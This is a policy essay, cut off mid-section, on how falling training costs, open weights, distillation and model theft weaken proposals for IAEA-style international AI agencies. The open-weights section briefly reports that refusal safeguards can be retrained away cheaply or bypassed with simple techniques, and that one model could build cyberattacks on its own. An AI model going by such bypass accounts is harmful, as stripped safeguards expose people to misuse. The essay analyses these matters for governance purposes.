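# How falling costs of capability change the case for centralized international AI agencies

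## What an international AI agency would do and what it would need to control

A centralized international AI agency would be a body set up by states with its own powers to inspect the places where companies build AI systems, to license those systems, or to build AI systems itself. No such body exists. The idea drew wide attention in spring 2023, when OpenAI cofounders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed a counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for superintelligent AI (Klein and Patrick, 2024). The IAEA's inspectors check that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons.

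Many later proposals also borrow institutions from nuclear oversight, along with the assumption that building something dangerous requires an input that is scarce and conspicuous. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and producing either takes an industrial plant, so an agency can monitor bomb-making by monitoring the plants. In the AI proposals, the scarce input is chiefly a very large number of specialised chips. But developers need less computation each year to reach any given level of ability, and once a developer publishes a finished model, anyone can copy it. The case for an agency therefore depends on which of its tasks it could still perform after the thing it controls had become cheap.

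### How developers build and run a model

Modern AI systems are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with an enormous number of adjustable values called weights. To train one, a developer starts with weights that produce nonsense, feeds the network text or other data, measures how far its output is from the right one, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Training repeats this over trillions of fragments of text. A training run is one complete computation of this kind, and it produces a file of weights. Inference is running the finished model to get answers or actions. Both training and inference use compute, the computing power that specialised chips supply. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) lists compute, data and algorithms as the three technical inputs to AI, all of which require skilled people.

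Engineers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step such as a multiplication. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per weight for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. A model with a trillion weights and 17 trillion tokens of data therefore needs 6 × 10¹² × 1.7 × 10¹³, or about 10²⁶ FLOP. An Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, performs perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, so the run would occupy about 32,000 of these chips for three months.

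Inference takes roughly two operations per weight per token, so a thousand-token answer from the same model takes 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, one fifty-billionth of the compute used to train it (though serving millions of users adds up). Training is expensive and visible, but the weights it produces would fit on a portable hard drive and be easy to carry away.

The frontier is the most capable models at any time and the developers that make them. According to Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, OpenAI used about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP to train GPT-2 and 2 × 10²⁵ to train GPT-4, a ten-thousandfold increase. He thought another ten-thousandfold increase was possible by 2030. That would take a data centre drawing five gigawatts, as much as the largest nuclear power plants produce, and hundreds of billions of dollars in investment. No university, start-up or open-source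 group could raise that much, and Belfield concluded that regulating frontier training would mean regulating a handful of very large companies.

### Why compute looked like a chokepoint

A chokepoint is an input or facility that a dangerous activity needs and that few actors can supply, so controlling it controls the activity. Electricity in general is not a chokepoint because, although every training run needs it, nearly every country generates it.

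Sastry and colleagues argue that data, algorithms and trained models are hard to control because people can share them easily without giving up their own copies. They argue that compute is easier to control for four reasons.

Compute is detectable because large-scale training takes thousands of chips in a building that uses a lot of power. It is excludable because a supplier can refuse to hand over a physical chip, whereas nobody can withhold an algorithm that has already been published. It is also quantifiable, so officials can write a rule around a number and check whether a developer has complied. For example, a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to notify the government above a compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. Finally, its supply chain is concentrated, with a few firms dominating the design of AI chips, their fabrication, and the making of the lithography machines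 that print their finest features.

The AI chip supply chain is even more concentrated than the nuclear one, which favors control. Belfield notes that each of the goods on the control lists of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of states that coordinates nuclear exports, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide. Many steps in the AI chip supply chain have between one and three.

All four are properties of chips and data centres. Governments worry about what a model can do, and the only link between the two is a rough correlation in which models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable. Belfield explains that regulators would rather tie their rules to dangerous abilities, but use this proxy because they often learn of an ability only after the developer has trained the model or even released it.

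Sastry and colleagues list several ways the correlation between compute and dangerous capabilities can fail, including better algorithms, better hardware, and narrow models that are dangerous despite using little compute. They also recommend exempting small-scale computing from any regime, to protect privacy and avoid concentrating power. That advice is sensible, but as training gets cheaper, dangerous abilities move closer to the scale of computing that a regulator following it would not monitor.

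### Four designs

"An IAEA for AI" can refer to several quite different institutions, and AI proposals that share a purpose can require completely different powers. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) offers a useful way to compare them. Its case studies examine nuclear, chemical, biological and export-control agreements by purpose, core powers, governance structure and record of non-compliance.

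An **inspectorate** would follow the IAEA model in the strict sense. IAEA staff compare what states have declared with what they can measure at enrichment plants and other sites. An AI agency's inspectors would read usage reports from large data centres, visit some of them, and check chip counts and power consumption against the training runs that developers had declared. War on the Rocks describes computing resources as moderately transparent because data centres and their power sources are visible, an agreement could compel operators to produce logs, and suitable hardware could provide evidence of how it had been used without disclosing the training process. Belfield describes a lighter check, in which an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared run, and the auditor learns nothing else about the work.

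An inspectorate needs access to sites but does not need the power to withhold anything. It cannot inspect sites it does not know about, and it depends on states tolerating its visits. According to War on the Rocks, nuclear test-ban negotiators fell short of a comprehensive ban and signed a treaty that left out underground tests, the one category that required intrusive verification.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is a bargain between countries with and without nuclear weapons. Those without them promise not to acquire them and accept inspection. In return, they get access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers commit to pursuing disarmament. The treaty is separate from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which states had founded more than a decade earlier. The daily work of administering such a bargain is mostly regulating trade, with officials approving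 some shipments and refusing others.

Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, under which only states that comply with an international agency's safeguards could import the most advanced AI chips. Officials would keep a registry with a unique identity for each chip, trace each chip's chain of custody and carry out random audits. Such a bargain works only if its members can withhold something that other states want and cannot get elsewhere.

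In a **joint laboratory**, states would develop AI together. Staff would train frontier models and guard the weights, and a governing board would decide who could use the results and for what. Belfield proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies, with frontier training runs consolidated at a few heavily secured sites. Security would be a large part of the work, because anyone who stole the weights would gain the capability without paying for the training. The research organisation RAND grades AI developers' security on five levels. When Belfield wrote, no company met the third, which would probably stop criminal syndicates or disloyal employees.

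Such a laboratory might compete with private developers, or its members might forbid everyone else from working at the frontier, which would make it a monopoly. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* revives the monopoly option, which many scholars and policymakers preferred for nuclear energy in the early atomic era. It argues that a monopoly would require less invasive monitoring, but might reduce national sovereignty. If all large training runs outside the laboratory are illegal, inspectors only have to detect them, not judge whether their purpose is acceptable. But the monopoly's members must then be able to prevent everyone else from obtaining large amounts of compute.

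An international AI agency could certify national regulators. The International Civil Aviation Organization plays a similar role in aviation, setting safety standards and auditing how well national authorities apply them, while those authorities license pilots and airlines. The standards have force because a country can turn away aircraft from a state whose oversight falls short. An AI certifier would send auditors to government offices more often than to data centres. The auditors would check whether the national regulator is told about training runs in advance, whether independent testers get access to models, and whether anyone has the power to stop a release.

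This is the least intrusive design, and it requires the least monitoring by the central body itself. But the central body would miss whatever the regulators it certifies miss. Someone would also still have to withhold something from states that fail certification. In Belfield's scheme that is again chips, which states without a certified regime could not import.

He combines all four designs, which are compatible, but they are worth distinguishing because they depend on different properties of compute. The inspectorate mainly needs compute to be detectable, while the bargain needs it to be excludable and its supply chain to be concentrated.

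### Who is proposing what in 2026

Belfield's scheme is the most detailed of the current ones. He explicitly assumes that progress at the frontier will continue to depend heavily on more compute. He writes that his four institutions would be "much less motivating" if the relationship between scale and performance broke down, algorithms improved significantly, or developers learned to spread training across many sites.

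Robinson and Üzümcü (2026) argue the general case in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, pointing to nuclear weapons and infectious diseases as global risks that the world has already managed to govern. Mary Robinson is a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü once led the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which Lawfare treats alongside the IAEA as a possible model for AI. The Elders, a group of former leaders that includes Robinson, first called for an international AI safety body in May 2023, and Robinson reaffirmed that call in 2024.

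In September 2026 Ivonne A-Baki, an Ecuadorian and Lebanese diplomat and Tonga's nominee among eight candidates for UN Secretary-General, called for states to regulate AI in the same way as nuclear weapons. In an AFP interview published in Lrytas' *Kandidatė į JT vadoves* (2026), she said that the United States and China had to agree on the technology's future, and conceded that paralysis in the Security Council was a problem. Her proposal leaves open which nuclear institution AI regulation should copy, and the inspectorate and the bargain would require very different things of Washington and Beijing.

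Martin and Kelly (2026), two law professors writing in Just Security that November, argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier development is the rational choice for both the US and China. In the sequel, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), they argue that states can constrain frontier development and deployment in ways that can be verified, reported and independently audited. If they are right about incentives, an agency would need to offer fewer rewards, because each state would already want restraint. Each would mainly want proof that the other was complying, which an inspectorate could provide. At the strictest end of the range, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, favours shutting down research towards superintelligence and sets specific numerical limits.

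### What the United Nations has

The UN has two bodies devoted to AI governance, and neither resembles any of the four designs. One is a forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and the other is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. UN News (2025) reported in September 2025 that they were being set up. The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and the Panel released a preliminary report there on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the Panel, told the meeting that he saw no sign of development slowing down (UNRIC, *From AI to ‘killer robots’*).

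The Dialogue lets governments talk and the Panel gives them a common body of evidence. Neither can enter a data centre, demand records from a company, license a training run or withhold chips. Secretary-General António Guterres described their roles similarly to the Security Council on 24 November 2026. He said states should use the two bodies to agree on common baselines for frontier systems and common methods for verifying risks, and should work towards a framework for managing AI risk with "credible and independent oversight" (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). He wants that framework within a year. States could start by agreeing on safety measures, testing and basic requirements for oversight (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). Guterres leaves office at the end of 2026, so the deadline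 will fall during his successor's term. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) warns that fast progress may become politically feasible only in a crisis.

### Which tasks fail when the controlled thing gets cheap

Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, thinks an IAEA for AI is unlikely because nobody can control the spread of the technology. In Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026), he said that advocates of a comprehensive ban must explain how they would verify it, and that verification is technically "practically impossible". He pointed to the secrecy of advanced projects, the number of users, and how quickly dual-use AI, which has both peaceful and harmful uses, spreads into other systems. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, calls proposals for a narrower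 agreement, against AI-made biological weapons, "disconnected from reality".

Kozyulin's reasons count more against some agency designs than others. Secrecy makes a few large developers harder to oversee, though the size of their data centres partly reduces this problem. The number of users makes finished models hard to control, and inspecting data centres for large training runs does not help with that.

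Falling costs would strengthen his point. The run of 10²⁶ FLOP described earlier needs 32,000 chips and, with cooling, roughly 45 megawatts. If better methods let a developer reach the same ability with a hundredth of the computation, the run would need only 320 chips and less than half a megawatt, an ordinary load for a commercial building. An inspectorate would lose most of the signs that made the run detectable. The bargain would also weaken, because chips already sold would be enough and refusing to sell new ones would come too late. A joint laboratory could continue its research and would lose only its monopoly, if it had one. The certifier would still have influence over companies that sell openly and want approval, but little over anyone who prefers to hide. Testing models and sharing evidence would be largely unaffected, because they depend on expertise and access to the models.

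The example, however, holds the ability fixed. Leading developers can use cheaper methods too, and can spend the savings on training something more capable. The largest runs may then stay as big and as visible as ever while last year's abilities spread. An agency that supervises whatever is at the frontier could therefore keep its chokepoint for a long time, but one that promises to keep a particular ability out of circulation can do so only for a limited time, which depends on how fast the cost of that ability falls.

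## Why the cost of training a given capability falls, and how fast

Training a model to a fixed level of ability gets cheaper because a dollar buys more computation each year, and because developers learn to get the same result from less of it. For example, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) report in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

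The two causes account for nearly all of that drop. The computation a dollar buys on AI chips was doubling about every two years, a factor of 1.4 a year. Better algorithms were halving the compute needed for this accuracy every nine months, a factor of 2.5 a year. Together they imply that costs fell by a factor of 3.6 a year, close to the 3.8 a year that gives a fall from $1,000 to $5 in four years.

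### From money to performance

Pilz and colleagues treat training as two conversions. A developer spends *i* dollars, and hardware turns the money into a quantity of compute, *c* = *f*ₕ(*i*). Algorithms then turn the compute into performance, *p* = *f*ₐ(*c*). Putting one inside the other gives

*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)).

The paper uses "performance" to mean something a developer can measure directly, such as how well the model predicts text it has not seen. A capability is something the model can do, such as finding a flaw in a program, and in the paper's examples it appears once performance passes some threshold. More money buys more compute, and more compute gives better performance. Over time, the same money also buys more compute and the same compute gives better performance, so next year the same investment *i* yields a higher performance *p*.

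Training a model to a given level of performance takes less money each year, so more actors can reach that level over time. This is the access effect. The same budget also buys a better model each year, and this performance effect benefits everyone, including whoever was already ahead.

Pilz and colleagues illustrate the two effects with a large investor, a mid-sized company and an individual, none of whom can yet afford some Capability X. The large investor reaches it after one round of efficiency gains, the company after a second, and the individual after a third. By then the large investor has moved far beyond X and may have found capabilities that nobody else has.

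The leader stays ahead because an efficiency gain multiplies every developer's effective compute by the same factor. A developer who outspends a rival a hundredfold still has a hundred times as much effective compute after the gain. More developers can therefore reach a given capability without closing the gap with the leader.

The real gap has tended to be wider than this simple version implies because leaders have raised their budgets. Training GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million three years later. Leading developers have also largely stopped publishing their methods, and several companies design their own chips, so rivals do not get every improvement immediately.

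The leader's advantage shrinks when there is a ceiling on useful performance. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and no amount of extra compute makes them noticeably more useful. At a ceiling, the performance effect stops but the access effect continues, so smaller actors catch up. Steeply diminishing returns narrow the gap in much the same way. A small advantage still matters in trading or litigation, where only beating the opponent counts. In biology, a lead may be of little use to the defender even without a ceiling, because a very good protein model may fail to find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a slightly worse one.

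Large investors do not always reach a capability first. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-structure predictor, took about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, a thousandth as much as GPT-3. A narrow model with a dangerous use could therefore first appear at a level of compute well below the frontier, though Pilz and colleagues expect most dangerous capabilities to emerge in large general-purpose models.

### Measuring the catch-up rate

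Hardware prices are fairly easy to track. The catch-up rate, the factor by which the training compute needed for a fixed capability falls each year, is much harder to measure. Researchers need to know how much compute went into each model, which companies increasingly keep secret. They also need a test that can compare models released years apart, but most tests become too easy within a year or two.

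The most commonly quoted estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls about threefold a year. It comes from work that Anson Ho and colleagues published in 2024. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that, across 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, the compute needed halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), which is a 2.7-fold fall each year (1.8 to 6.3). The estimate covers only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out post-training, in which developers teach the model to follow instructions or to reason at length before answering, and which has since become far more important.

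A later estimate of about six times a year rests on a broader measure of ability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined results from 38 tests to place 179 models on a single scale. The research group Epoch AI now publishes an updated version as its Capabilities Index. They then assumed that

score = *k* × ln(training FLOP) + *q*,

where *k* is the gain in score from extra compute and *q* is the quality of a model's algorithms and data. To isolate *k*, they compared models of different sizes within the same family, because a family shares one recipe. Three generations of Meta's Llama models gave an average *k* of 0.168. Among the most capable models, *q* rose by 0.297 a year. For the score to stay the same while *q* rises that much, ln(FLOP) has to fall by 0.297/0.168, or 1.77, and *e* to the power 1.77 is about 6.

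The weak point is *k*, which is estimated from twelve models. The Llama 2 family alone would give a rate of 4 and the Llama 3.1 family a rate of 20, and the full range is 1 to 50. The formula also assumes that progress is equally fast at every size of training run, which is doubtful.

The highest of the well-known estimates comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk. Scher took models from 2023 to 2025 and their scores on a published index that averages ten tests. For each score level, he found every model that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, then fitted a line to those models. The slope of the line is the catch-up rate at that level. The median across levels was 16 times a year, and an average weighted toward the levels he trusted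 was about 60.

One pair of models from the Chinese company Alibaba makes the result easier to believe. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, took roughly an eleventh of the compute to train, and did better on the tests. At that rate, the compute needed for training falls nearly 50-fold a year. However, the newer model generated about seven times as much text to complete the same tests, which added to the cost of using it and offset some of the saving in training.

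Readers raised several objections when Scher posted the analysis online. The slopes at different score levels ranged from 2x to 30,000x a year, which suggests a fragile method. One critic argued that the result depended on two models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient training, which made later models look efficient by comparison. When Scher excluded them, the average fell from 57x to 44x, the median stayed at 16x, and the critic withdrew that claim. Other objections have held up better. Developers increasingly tune their models to the tests, test questions leak into training data, and reasoning models shift compute from training to use, all of which make catch-up look faster than it is.

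The two estimates are closer than one would expect from the argument. Scher's overall estimate, which also draws on other research, is 20 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. His critic forecast a fall in training compute at one score level equivalent to 13 times over the year to September 2026, but expected the true rate of progress to be somewhat lower.

### The estimates from 2026

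Newer work has not narrowed the range much. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Ho's best guess, now counting post-training, was around 10 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. He called the evidence "pretty shoddy" and noted that one critique of his earlier work implied that progress might be up to nine times slower than he had estimated.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, list estimates that training efficiency grows by a factor of 3 a year for pretraining, and by factors of 3.5 and 10 in two estimates for the whole training process. They warn that compute figures for models since 2024 are uncertain. They also give a figure that relies less on statistics: better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's accuracy at predicting text by a factor of 700 between 2019 and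 2026, or about 2.5 times a year.

Tadepalli pooled four estimates in October 2026 and also arrived at roughly 2.5, though he gave most weight to the cost of running models rather than training them. He found that sources disagree about the rate of efficiency progress by a factor of ten. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February, lists three other figures, including a guess of about 4 times a year by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. These three figures correspond to halving times of six to eight months. At the bottom of the range, Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, puts progress at about 1.6 times a year when data and model size stay the same.

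Much of this disagreement is about what to count. Progress looks slowest when only the algorithms may change. It looks faster when developers may also change the size of the model and the data, faster still when post-training is included, and fastest when finished products are compared by their test scores. Ho points out that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released almost six years later, do not differ enough in design to explain the million-fold gain that a rate of 10 times a year would imply. He thinks most of the gain came from better data, including data generated by other models.

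Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, can greatly reduce the compute needed for training. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the ability of the model it learned from with 3% of the training compute.

The broad count is the right one for judging how soon a newcomer could reproduce a dangerous capability, because newcomers can also use better data and post-training. The pretraining figure of 3 is therefore too low, and the figure of 60 is probably too high, because tuning to the tests inflates scores. A fair central guess is about 10, though neither 3 nor 20 would be surprising. Part of any such rate also depends on the leaders' models, because distillation requires a model that already exists and that the newcomer can query.

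### Larger runs gain more

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested whether progress helps everyone equally, as a single rate suggests, by rebuilding the history of language models on a small scale. They started from the 2024 estimate by Ho's group, which implies that pretraining became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, and tried to find where the gain came from.

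First they took a small modern model and replaced its components one at a time with older versions, measuring how much more compute it then needed to reach the same accuracy. Most replacements less than doubled the compute needed. Multiplying the separate gains gave a 21.7-fold saving, but the improvements overlapped, and together they saved only 7.9-fold. Adding published estimates for techniques they had not tested brought the total to about 76-fold. They could therefore account for less than a 100-fold gain at small scale, far short of the supposed 22,000-fold gain.

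Next they trained models of increasing size to compare the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, the older design it replaced. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, from about 8 times at a low level of accuracy to 29 times at a higher one. Extrapolating to the largest training runs typical of 2023 gives a factor of 352 for the switch to an early form of the transformer.

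A second improvement also grows with scale. Around 2022, developers learned that they had been making models too large and training them on too little data. Correcting the balance gave a further 3.7-fold gain. In total, the researchers could explain a 3,360-fold gain. The two changes that depend on scale account for 88% of this explained gain, measured in logarithms because the gains multiply.

The largest models in the experiments had under 30 million weights, and Ho calls extrapolating from them to full-sized training runs heroic. Gundlach and colleagues also did not test better data or post-training, which may matter most now. Still, they compared the two designs directly in an experiment, while most other estimates come from analyzing published models.

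They conclude that small developers have gained much less from better algorithms. Efficiency gains at the frontier ran into the thousands or more, while for developers with very little compute, algorithms improved about as fast as hardware. Small developers are also badly placed to discover the next big improvement, because it may look unimpressive, or even harmful, at the only scale they can afford to test.

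This limits the performance effect more than the access effect. Suppose a new method saves a factor of 5 on a run of 10¹⁸ FLOP and a factor of 100 on a run of 10²⁵. A hobbyist whose largest run is around 10¹⁸ FLOP gains only the factor of 5. But someone reproducing a capability that used to take 10²⁵ FLOP now needs only 10²³, because the saving depends on the size of the original run. Progress that favours scale can therefore bring last year's frontier within reach of a well-funded company while helping the hobbyist little.

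A million dollars also buys a lot of compute by the standards of these experiments. Even at 2021 prices of around 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, it buys 10²³ FLOP, several times the paper's typical figure of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP for the largest notable runs in 2023. The actors left behind have much less than a million dollars to spend.

Past rates of algorithmic progress are also an unreliable guide to future ones. A series of ever-larger modern models appears to become 63% more efficient every year when compared with the LSTM, but shows only a one-time twofold gain when compared with an ordinary transformer. A high measured rate may therefore mostly reflect developers building bigger models with methods they already had. If so, anything that stopped training runs from growing would also slow algorithmic progress.

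### Whether small budgets converge on large ones

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025), by three of the same researchers, seems to point the other way. It compares a leader whose spending grows by a factor of 3.6 each year with a "meek" developer who spends a constant $1,000 a year on training. Both start with the same budget, and both benefit from chips that improve by a factor of 1.4 each year and algorithms that improve by a factor of 2.8.

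They measure ability by loss, the error a model makes when it predicts text, so lower is better. Their formula is

loss = 1.7 + 1,070 × *C*^(−0.155),

where *C* is training compute, adjusted for better algorithms. No amount of compute removes the 1.7. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30% of whatever error remains above it, so the leader is soon paying enormous sums for tiny improvements. With these numbers, the gap between the two developers peaks after a little over three years at about 0.20. After ten years it is down to 0.09, although the leader now spends over 300,000 times as much.

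The timing is sensitive to the formula. An earlier version of the scaling law, with a smaller exponent, puts the peak at about ten years. Evidence from real models is mixed. Models that are cheap to run have narrowed the gap with the best ones, but when Gundlach and colleagues used the number of weights as a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap looked constant or even growing.

Although the gap in loss shrinks, the meek developer takes longer and longer to catch up to each level the leader has reached. On the same assumptions, it matches the leader's year-five performance in about year ten, and the leader's year-ten performance in about year nineteen. Whether the gap or the delay matters more depends on the danger in question. If a fixed level of ability is enough to help someone make a weapon, the important thing is when a developer with a small budget can reach it, and the leader's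 later improvements don't change that date. If the danger lies in outdoing an opponent, as when one side's software attacks and the other's defends, a small difference in loss could still decide the result.

The paper allows for this exception, and for a second one that has become more important. Its argument assumes that models learn to imitate a fixed body of human text. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and developers reward success, has no such fixed target, and neither does training on model-generated data. Frontier developers now rely heavily on both. The case for convergence is therefore much weaker for skills that models learn by practice than for those they learn from existing text.

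Gundlach and colleagues call the period of large gaps a "governance window", when rules aimed at a few large developers can still work and those developers can learn to handle powerful models before everyone has them. They add that the same period gives a small group time to gather power.

### How long a smaller actor has to wait

The pieces combine into a simple formula. Let a capability cost *K* dollars to train when it first appears, and let another actor have a budget of *B*. Hardware improves by a factor *h* each year and the catch-up rate is *r*, so after *t* years the cost is *K*/(*hr*)ᵗ. The wait ends when this equals *B*, which happens after

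*t* = ln(*K*/*B*) / ln(*hr*) years.

If a capability first costs $100 million and an actor has $1 million, *K*/*B* is 100. If hardware improves by a factor of 1.3 each year, slightly slower than doubling every two years, the actor must wait ln(100)/ln(1.3*r*) years.

| Catch-up rate *r* | Where the rate comes from | Wait in years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Low end of Epoch AI's 2026 interval | 4.8 |
| 3 | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3.4 |
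| 6 | Capability index | 2.2 |
| 10 | Epoch AI's 2026 best guess | 1.8 |
| 20 | Scher's overall estimate | 1.4 |
| 50 | High end of Epoch AI's 2026 interval | 1.1 |

The wait depends on the logarithm of the rate, so it is less uncertain than the rate itself. Between the top and bottom rows, the rate differs by a factor of 25 but the wait by a factor of only about four. The wait also depends on the logarithm of the budget, so a much smaller budget adds relatively little delay. At *r* = 3, an actor with $10,000 waits 6.8 years, only twice as long as one with $1 million, while an actor with $10 million waits 1.7 years. If the original developer still spends $100 million, it can do a hundred times as much with that money by the end of the $1 million actor's wait as it could at the start.

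Only *r* reduces the number of FLOP a run requires. Cheaper hardware lowers the cost of the run without changing its FLOP count. This distinction matters for any treaty that sets its limits in FLOP.

The formula counts only the cost of one successful run, but developers also pay for many unsuccessful ones. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, with the rest going to experiments. They cite similar ratios for Chinese companies. If the smaller actor had to split its $1 million the same way, it would have $100,000 for the final run, and the wait would rise to 5.1 years at *r* = 3, 3.4 at *r* = 6 and 2.1 at *r* = 20. A follower should need fewer experiments than a pioneer, because it knows the goal is reachable and can often read how others reached it. These figures are therefore closer to an upper limit on the effect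 of experiments than to a forecast.

Skill and data are harder to express in years. Running thousands of chips as one machine takes experienced engineers, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. Leading companies also spend billions of dollars on data, including practice environments for reinforcement learning, and this work does not get cheaper when chips do. If better data explains much of the measured catch-up rate, an actor who cannot get such data will catch up more slowly.

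All of this lengthens the wait for someone who has to train a model from scratch, but anyone who can download the weights has to wait only until a developer releases them.

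## Open weights, copying and cheap use: capability without a training run

Someone who copies a finished model avoids nearly all the expense and delay of training one. The developer chooses when to publish a model's weights, and a government, a hospital and a teenager can then all download the same file on the same day. Everyone who can run the file gains the capability at once, rather than those with large budgets gaining it first.

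That developer need not be among the biggest spenders. Epoch AI estimates that the Beijing company Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train Kimi K2.5, which it released in January 2026 with open weights, which anyone may download, run and modify. Less than six months after OpenAI released GPT-5, Kimi came within two points of it on the Epoch Capabilities Index with about an eleventh of the compute, though Epoch labels its compute figure for GPT-5 speculative. Kimi's training run was far below the revoked US order's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP.

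A finished model can spread when its developer publishes the weights, someone steals them, or a competitor distils the model. An agency would have more control over some of these routes than others.

### Published weights

A company that keeps its weights private runs the model on its own servers, and most of its safeguards sit there too. It can monitor requests, filter answers, ban a customer, repair a weakness after someone finds it, or withdraw the model. It gives up all of these when it publishes the weights, because strangers then run the model on their own machines and pass copies to each other. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for dangerous abilities, calls the resulting risk of misuse "persistent and irreversible" in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

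The main safeguard that comes with downloaded weights is the model's training to refuse harmful requests. That training adjusts the weights, and anyone who holds them can adjust them again with far less compute than the original training took. The chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China estimated that this would cost a few thousand dollars for GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu. Retraining may not even be necessary. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards most of the time. Anthropic has an interest in that result because it sells closed models that compete with Zhipu's, but AISI also found that safeguards were little obstacle when it tested earlier open models.

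An agency therefore has to use its powers before a model's weights are published. It could make testing a condition of release, or forbid release. A joint laboratory could keep its own weights private, and an agreement over chips could require importing states to stop their companies from publishing dangerous models. A power to recall a model after publication would be of very little use. An official who wrongly approves a closed model can reverse the decision the next day but can't undo an open release, which is a good reason to set a higher bar for open releases.

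A higher bar has drawbacks. Open models let a hospital keep its data on site, and a business can build on one without worrying that the developer will change or withdraw it. Some safety research also requires access to weights. But US oversight is currently lighter for open models. The White House's voluntary framework reviews certain closed frontier models for cyber risk and reportedly does not yet cover open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

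### Distillation and theft

Even if a developer keeps its weights private, a competitor can distil the model by training its own on the answers the developer sells. Distillation takes many more queries than an ordinary customer would make, so anyone doing it against the developer's wishes has to spread them over many accounts. According to the China Select Committee, the White House science office warned in April 2026 of "industrial-scale campaigns" of this kind, run mainly from China through proxy accounts. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reported that the office's director said in July that Moonshot may have operated a covert platform for distilling American models.

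It is hard to judge how much Chinese developers owe to distillation. The House chairmen attribute much of China's apparent progress to it, but the accusations come largely from a government that is competing with China. One episode suggests, though not conclusively, that distillation is not the whole explanation. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview model only to selected defenders, because the model could build sophisticated cyberattacks on its own. By September Anthropic judged that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 also had strong abilities of this kind, although Zhipu presumably had little chance to query Mythos. Zhipu may instead have distilled OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which made a similar jump in these abilities and was on public sale from late April.

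An agency's useful powers against distillation are those over the company that owns the stronger model. A licence could require the company to verify its customers, limit how much each can query the model, and tell other companies which accounts it has banned, since banned customers could otherwise switch to a rival. Auditors could check compliance. Inspecting data centres would help less, because distillation can make a competitor's training run too small to stand out.

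A thief gets the original model at full quality, and possibly one that its developer has not yet released. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, told Congress's China committee that shortages of capital, talent and semiconductors push China towards illegitimate means, and described an escalating campaign to steal American AI (Mahmood 2026). Successful thieves have good reason to keep quiet, so nobody can measure theft the way researchers measure published models. For the same reason, a theft would at first give the capability to one actor rather than to everyone.

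To prevent theft, an agency could set security standards and send inspectors to test them, or concentrate the most dangerous weights at a few guarded sites, as Belfield's joint laboratory would. Export controls on chips would do little to stop a thief, who needs only enough hardware to run the model.

### How far behind open models are

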